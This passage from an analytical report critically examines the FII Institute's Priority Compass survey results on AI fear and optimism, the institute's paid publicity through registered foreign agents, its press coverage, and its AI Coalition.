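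A better comparison is with 2022, when the institute last asked the question in its 2025 form and technology had 4%. By 2025, technology had risen from 2% to 10% in the South and fallen from 6% to 4% in the North. The two surveys did not cover all the same countries, and the 2022 list included Covid-19, which 21% of respondents put among their top three, leaving them one fewer choice for everything else. But eight points is a large rise for an item that started at 2% in the South, and it is a more believable sign of change than most of the survey's trends.

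### Whether fear of AI is growing

In 2024, 37% of respondents agreed that "technologies like ChatGPT and AI are a threat to society". In 2025, 54% agreed that AI tools were a threat, an apparent 17-point rise in fear.

The "threat" share may not have risen at all, because the answer options changed. In 2024, 37% agreed, 24% disagreed and 39% took no side. (Another passage in the 2024 edition puts the neutral share at 33%. The other 6% may have had no opinion.) In 2025, people had to choose between agreeing and disagreeing. The fairest simple comparison leaves out the people who took no side in 2024. Among those who did take a side, about 61% agreed (37 ÷ 61), so by that measure the share fell from 61% to 54%.

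That doesn't prove that fear declined. People who choose a neutral answer are probably less worried than those who readily agree, so forcing them to choose would probably pull the share down. If nobody changed their mind between the two surveys, getting from 37% to 54% would require 17 of the 39 neutral points to move to "agree" and the other 22 to "disagree". That is a split of 44% to 56%, which is plausible for people without strong views. The results are therefore consistent with no change in fear, or with a modest rise or fall.

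The 2025 statement also dropped the reference to ChatGPT, and Ipsos added eight countries. The 2023 and 2024 results are closer in form. Agreement that ChatGPT and AI were a threat fell from 41% to 37% between those years, but the polling team and some of the countries changed. The three editions provide no good evidence that fear of AI has grown.

The same change of format makes it harder to see a possible shift in the other direction on jobs. In 2024, 48% agreed that digital technologies create more jobs than they destroy, and only 16% disagreed. In 2025, 49% agreed that generative AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys, but about as many disagreed. The two statements differ too much to tell whether people became gloomier or simply expect less from generative AI than from digital technology in general.

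### The chart of rising optimism

The main trend in the 2025 edition has a similar fault. The FII Institute charts four years of answers under the question "Are things headed in the right direction?" and reports that optimism has risen sharply. The share who were positive about their own lives rose 16 points in a year, to 76%. The share who were positive about their country rose 14 points, and the share who were positive about the world rose 13.

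The figures for 2022 to 2024 on that chart are identical to those the FII Institute published a year earlier as levels of satisfaction. In 2024 Ipsos asked people how satisfied they were with their own life, their country and the world, and they could give a neutral answer. In 2025 it asked whether things were going in the right direction or were on the wrong track. These questions differ because people can be dissatisfied with their country and still think it is going in the right direction.

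Leaving out the neutral answers from 2024 again shows how much the format could matter.

| | Satisfied, 2024 | Satisfied, 2024, without neutral answers | Right direction, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own life | 60% | 74% | 76% |
| Country | 34% | 41% | 48% |
| World | 24% | 32% | 37% |

The increases shrink from 16, 14 and 13 points to 2, 7 and 5. Even these smaller increases come from comparing answers about satisfaction with answers about direction, so we can't conclude from them that people became more optimistic.

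Two questions about technology allow a fairer comparison because their wording stayed much the same. The share of people optimistic that innovation and technology would improve living conditions rose from 49% in 2024 to 55% in 2025, and the share who were pessimistic fell from 21% to 17%. (The 2025 chart labels the older figures "2022", but the text and the previous edition both date them to 2024.) The share who considered generative AI tools important in their daily lives rose from 53% to 59%, with gains of five points in the North and six in the South.

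The five southern countries that Ipsos added to the 14 it had already surveyed are unlikely to explain the southern gain in the use of AI tools. If the original 14 had stayed at 67%, the new five would have needed to average about 90% to lift the group to 73%, and the highest figure for any country in 2025 was 92%. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that AI became more useful to the people it reached, but it can't show whether they became more afraid of it.

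### National figures that cannot be right

The 2025 edition also contains an error in a passage about AI as a threat to society. The institute names the United Kingdom and South Africa as the countries most likely to regard AI tools as a threat, at 82%, and Japan and China as the least likely, at 51% and 55%.

These figures don't fit the published averages. China is in the Global South group, where 53% on average called AI a threat. If China's 55% were the lowest figure in the South, every southern country would be above the southern average, which is impossible. The figures also conflict with the institute's overall average of 54%. With Japan at 51%, two countries at 82% and the other 29 at 55% or more, the average for all 32 would be at least 56.6%.

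The most likely explanation is that the national figures belong to another question. Just before giving them, the institute reports that 73% of people think big technology companies have too much power compared with governments. A range from 51% to 82% is consistent with that average. If so, the 82% for the United Kingdom measures distrust of big technology companies, and the survey's published text gives no reliable figure for how many Britons see AI as a threat.

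## Who has noticed or used the publications

The institute pays public relations firms to interest journalists in its conferences, leaders and research. The conferences and leaders seem to have had more coverage than the research. It is hard to find a government or company that has acted on the publications. The institute itself made the clearest attempt to base policy on the Priority Compass, when it promoted its AI Coalition in 2023.

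### Promotion

The FII Institute released the 2024 Compass on 29 October, the first day of that year's Riyadh conference, with a press release titled *Major Survey Reveals Global Citizen Confidence Crisis* (2024). In the days before, the New York firm Prosek Partners offered journalists an early copy under embargo until 3 a.m. New York time on the 29th. When one journalist accepted, Prosek sent the report and offered an interview with Attias, then the institute's chief executive.

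AI played a small part in this campaign. Prosek's email summarised the results on satisfaction, corruption, the cost of living and readiness for the digital age, but none of the results on AI. AI came last in the press release's list of ten findings. The institute reported there that 37% saw AI as a potential threat and 39% were "uncertain", although the survey had recorded the 39% as neutral, which can also mean indifferent.

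Prosek works for the institute as a registered foreign agent, number 7435, under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act. Its contract covers media relations for the institute's conferences and speaking engagements for its leaders, according to Prosek Partners' *Supplemental Statement* (2025). The institute paid the firm $267,300 in the six months to January 2025. Most entries in the firm's log of contacts are conference invitations or offers of interviews and speakers. For example, Prosek suggested Diamandis as a commentator on AI trends and Attias as a speaker at business events. It also offered an article based on the Compass data.

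The institute was still a client of Prosek Partners in the half-year covered by the firm's *Supplemental Statement* (2026). In January 2026 Prosek Partners (2026) offered Attias to journalists as a source on how companies and governments were using AI.

FARA can apply to anyone who does public relations in the United States for a foreign organisation, whether or not a government owns it. The law's main purpose, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is to let the public know who is behind attempts to influence American opinion. Agents must disclose their activities and label the material they send out. Registration doesn't mean that Prosek did anything wrong, that the Saudi government wrote its emails or that the survey is inaccurate. The department accepts filings without endorsing their accuracy. Prosek said it had labelled its material and had not dealt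 with American officials on the institute's behalf.

Without the label, a recipient might not know who owns the institute. In *Global Forum Speaker* (2024), a pitch to an event organiser, Prosek Partners introduced Attias as chief executive of a "global thinktank".

### Press coverage

A web search and a search of recent news found no independent article about the Compass's results. This is weak evidence that none exists, because two searches can easily miss articles that are behind paywalls, are in other languages or mention the survey only in passing. At least one journalist took the early copy and may well have used it.

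Republished press releases are easier to find. Kyodo News PR Wire, a Japanese distribution service, carried the FII Institute (2024) release a day after the launch and noted that the text appeared exactly as the issuer supplied it. Copies like this add to the web pages that mention the survey, but no journalist has judged whether the results are sound or interesting.

Kyodo's service reproduced two mistakes the institute made in describing its survey results. The first finding on the institute's list is that "levels of dissatisfaction are plummeting worldwide", but the survey found the opposite. The share of people satisfied with the state of the world had fallen by 11 percentage points, from 35% to 24%. The institute also called this an "11% drop", although it is a drop of nearly a third.

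The London business newspaper City AM published a longer piece, *The FII Institute's PRIORITY Compass Global Citizen Survey* (2024), shortly before the launch. It explains the purpose of the survey, summarises the 2023 results and quotes only Attias and Al-Rumayyan. It repeats a claim that concern about the cost of living had risen by 30% since 2022, without mentioning that the two surveys covered different countries. The piece is promotional in content and shouldn't count as independent reporting, but it is unclear whether the institute paid for it.

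The Washington Examiner reported independently on the publicity, rather than the research, in *Saudi cash buys meetings with senators and prime media coverage*, which compared FARA filings with Attias's appearances in the American media. An agent offered Fortune an essay by Attias in June 2024, and the magazine published one in July. Prosek contacted CNN in December about a podcast, and Attias appeared on it a month later. CNBC interviewed Attias in February 2025 after four approaches. None of the three outlets responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

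The Examiner calls this "buying influence", which overstates its evidence. Newsrooms routinely find guests through public relations firms, and the article doesn't show that the institute paid any of these outlets. The timing suggests that the pitches worked, but they drew attention to Attias, and the article mentions neither the Compass nor any of the AI reports.

Some journalists may also have had a reason to stay on good terms with the institute. Prosek invited many of them to the 2024 conference as "media contributors", and discussed with CNN whether the podcast's presenter might moderate a session in Miami. Reporters who accept such roles can still criticize the host, but it is more awkward for them to do so.

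A much larger measure of attention comes from the media-monitoring company CARMA, whose *FII Global Insights Report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 16,000 media articles and 26,000 social media posts about the conference and the wider discussion around it. An article about a deal signed in Riyadh would presumably count even if its author had never opened one of the institute's reports. The total therefore reflects interest in the conference and can't be used to estimate how many people read the research.

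### Citations and policy use

Citations in academic papers, government documents or United Nations reports would be better evidence of use than press coverage. It is unclear how many there are, and the institute's publicity gives little indication. In the 2024 press release, the institute promised that the research "will inform these discussions" at the conference, but gave no example of a government, company or international body that had acted on either of the two earlier editions.

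Researchers also have a good reason to choose other polls. Publications that collect data on AI, such as Stanford's yearly AI Index, might use the Compass, but its questions keep changing, so it would be of little use for showing trends in opinion.

Citations would be an imperfect measure of the AI reports' influence. Scholars would normally cite the studies that Sachs reviews, or the older Accenture report behind the $10.3 trillion figure, rather than the AI reports themselves. Investors can act on a report without citing it. A low citation count would therefore show that the reports had contributed little to research, but people could still have used them.

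### The AI Coalition

The FII Institute made its most ambitious claim about AI governance in December 2023, when nearly 1,000 business and finance leaders attended its summit in Hong Kong. The headline of *Global leaders at Asia FII PRIORITY Summit agree on a program* (2023) announced an agreement on a programme of work to speed up "global AI alignment efforts". The text below it makes a weaker claim, that leaders met "to review the work program" of the FII AI Coalition, and names no government or company that signed up.

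The institute described the coalition as a private-sector effort that brought together investors, companies, government leaders and academics, but its announcement didn't list the members. Eric Pulier, chief executive of the technology company Vatom, was a co-chair. Caroline Yap, a managing director in Google's AI business, co-chaired the AI meeting in Hong Kong, but that doesn't establish that Google joined the coalition.

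AI researchers usually take "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, even when it is too capable for people to check all its work. The coalition mostly used the word to mean fitting local culture. It promised a blueprint for building "locally-aligned models reflective of local culture and values", and Pulier called for locally trained models that reflect "all customs and traditions, not just one".

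The two meanings overlap because anyone who aligns an AI system has to decide whose values it should follow. But a model could describe a country's customs perfectly and still mislead its users or ignore their instructions. Local training would not solve that problem, and a government and its critics may well disagree about who should decide what the local values are.

Besides the blueprint, the coalition planned to map solutions to global AI risks and help find resources for them. It also offered other AI initiatives a place to meet and cooperate, and wanted a voice in international efforts. It gave itself a year for this work and planned to report on progress at each of the institute's Priority summits. Only the blueprint is specific enough for an outsider to check easily.

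The announcement is also the best-documented use of the Compass in an argument about AI policy. The institute justified the coalition with three results from the 2023 survey: 46% of people thought generative AI could add value to their everyday lives, 41% saw it as a threat to society, and 62% wanted governments to do more to regulate its impact. The survey statement behind the 62% figure was about technology in general, so the institute made the demand sound more specific than it was.

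The proposed response doesn't follow very well from the survey either. Respondents asked for more government regulation, and the institute offered a coalition led by the private sector. Companies can do useful work on AI risks while governments prepare rules, but a voluntary coalition can't compel a developer to do anything. A poll showing support for regulation also doesn't give such a group a mandate to speak for the public.

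It is unclear whether the coalition finished its blueprint or reported on its progress. The later AI Inclusive initiative shares the coalition's interest in emerging markets and has its own section in the FII Institute's annual report for 2025, so it may have taken over part of the coalition's work. But the initiative is mainly about helping countries adopt AI, whereas the coalition listed preparing for global risks first.

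### Influence, image and independence

The best argument for the institute's influence is that it brings investors and officials together. A minister might hear a Compass figure on a panel in Riyadh and remember it when drawing up a budget, without citing it. The 2024 conference had more than 200 panels and thousands of delegates, so it would be surprising if nobody had picked up an idea there. Because this kind of influence is hard to trace, a lack of citations is only weak evidence against it, and the institute can't demonstrate it by counting delegates.

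Another reason attendance is a poor measure of respect for the research is that some speakers may be paid to come. The contract for the institute's February 2025 summit in Miami, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit B* (2025), includes fees for some expert speakers as well as flights and hotel rooms. Conferences often pay such costs, but a speaker who accepts them hasn't necessarily endorsed the host's publications.

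Critics see the institute's publicity as part of a Saudi effort to improve the kingdom's image. The Washington Examiner identified 15 active lobbying agreements linked to the Saudi government, worth more than $2 million a month, and described Prosek's work as an attempt to shift public conversation in the kingdom's favour. According to the article, the PIF and the institute together paid Prosek nearly $300,000 a month. If the institute's share was still about $45,000, the PIF paid most of it. The article includes no reply from the institute. Participants such as Yap have given a different reason for taking part, calling the AI Coalition "a wonderful opportunity for the private sector to lead".

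The publicity for the Compass gives the critics some support. In its 2024 press release, the institute highlighted individual results for only three countries: confidence had dropped in the United States, India was the only country to put the environment first, and Saudi citizens were the most satisfied with their own lives, at 84%. The Saudi figure may be accurate, but a state-owned institute has an interest in advertising it. Prosek's email to the journalist who accepted the embargo left the figure out, though, so it was hardly central to the campaign.

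The institute's independence is also disputed. Fleishman-Hillard, an American public relations firm hired for the March 2026 summit in Miami, had to describe the institute's relationship with the Saudi state on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). The firm declared under penalty of perjury that a foreign government or other foreign body owns and finances the institute but does not supervise, direct or control it. It also said that the trustees were appointed by Saudi royal decree. Authors may well be free to write what they like under this arrangement, but the power to appoint a board gives its holder considerable control.

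Attias had a separate conflict of interest because he was the institute's chief executive and also had a business interest in its conferences. Richard Attias & Associates produced the February 2025 summit, and Attias signed the company's U.S. Department of Justice filing while he was the institute's chief executive. The firm's work included developing the programme and discussing topics with speakers, "some of which are related to U.S. policy".
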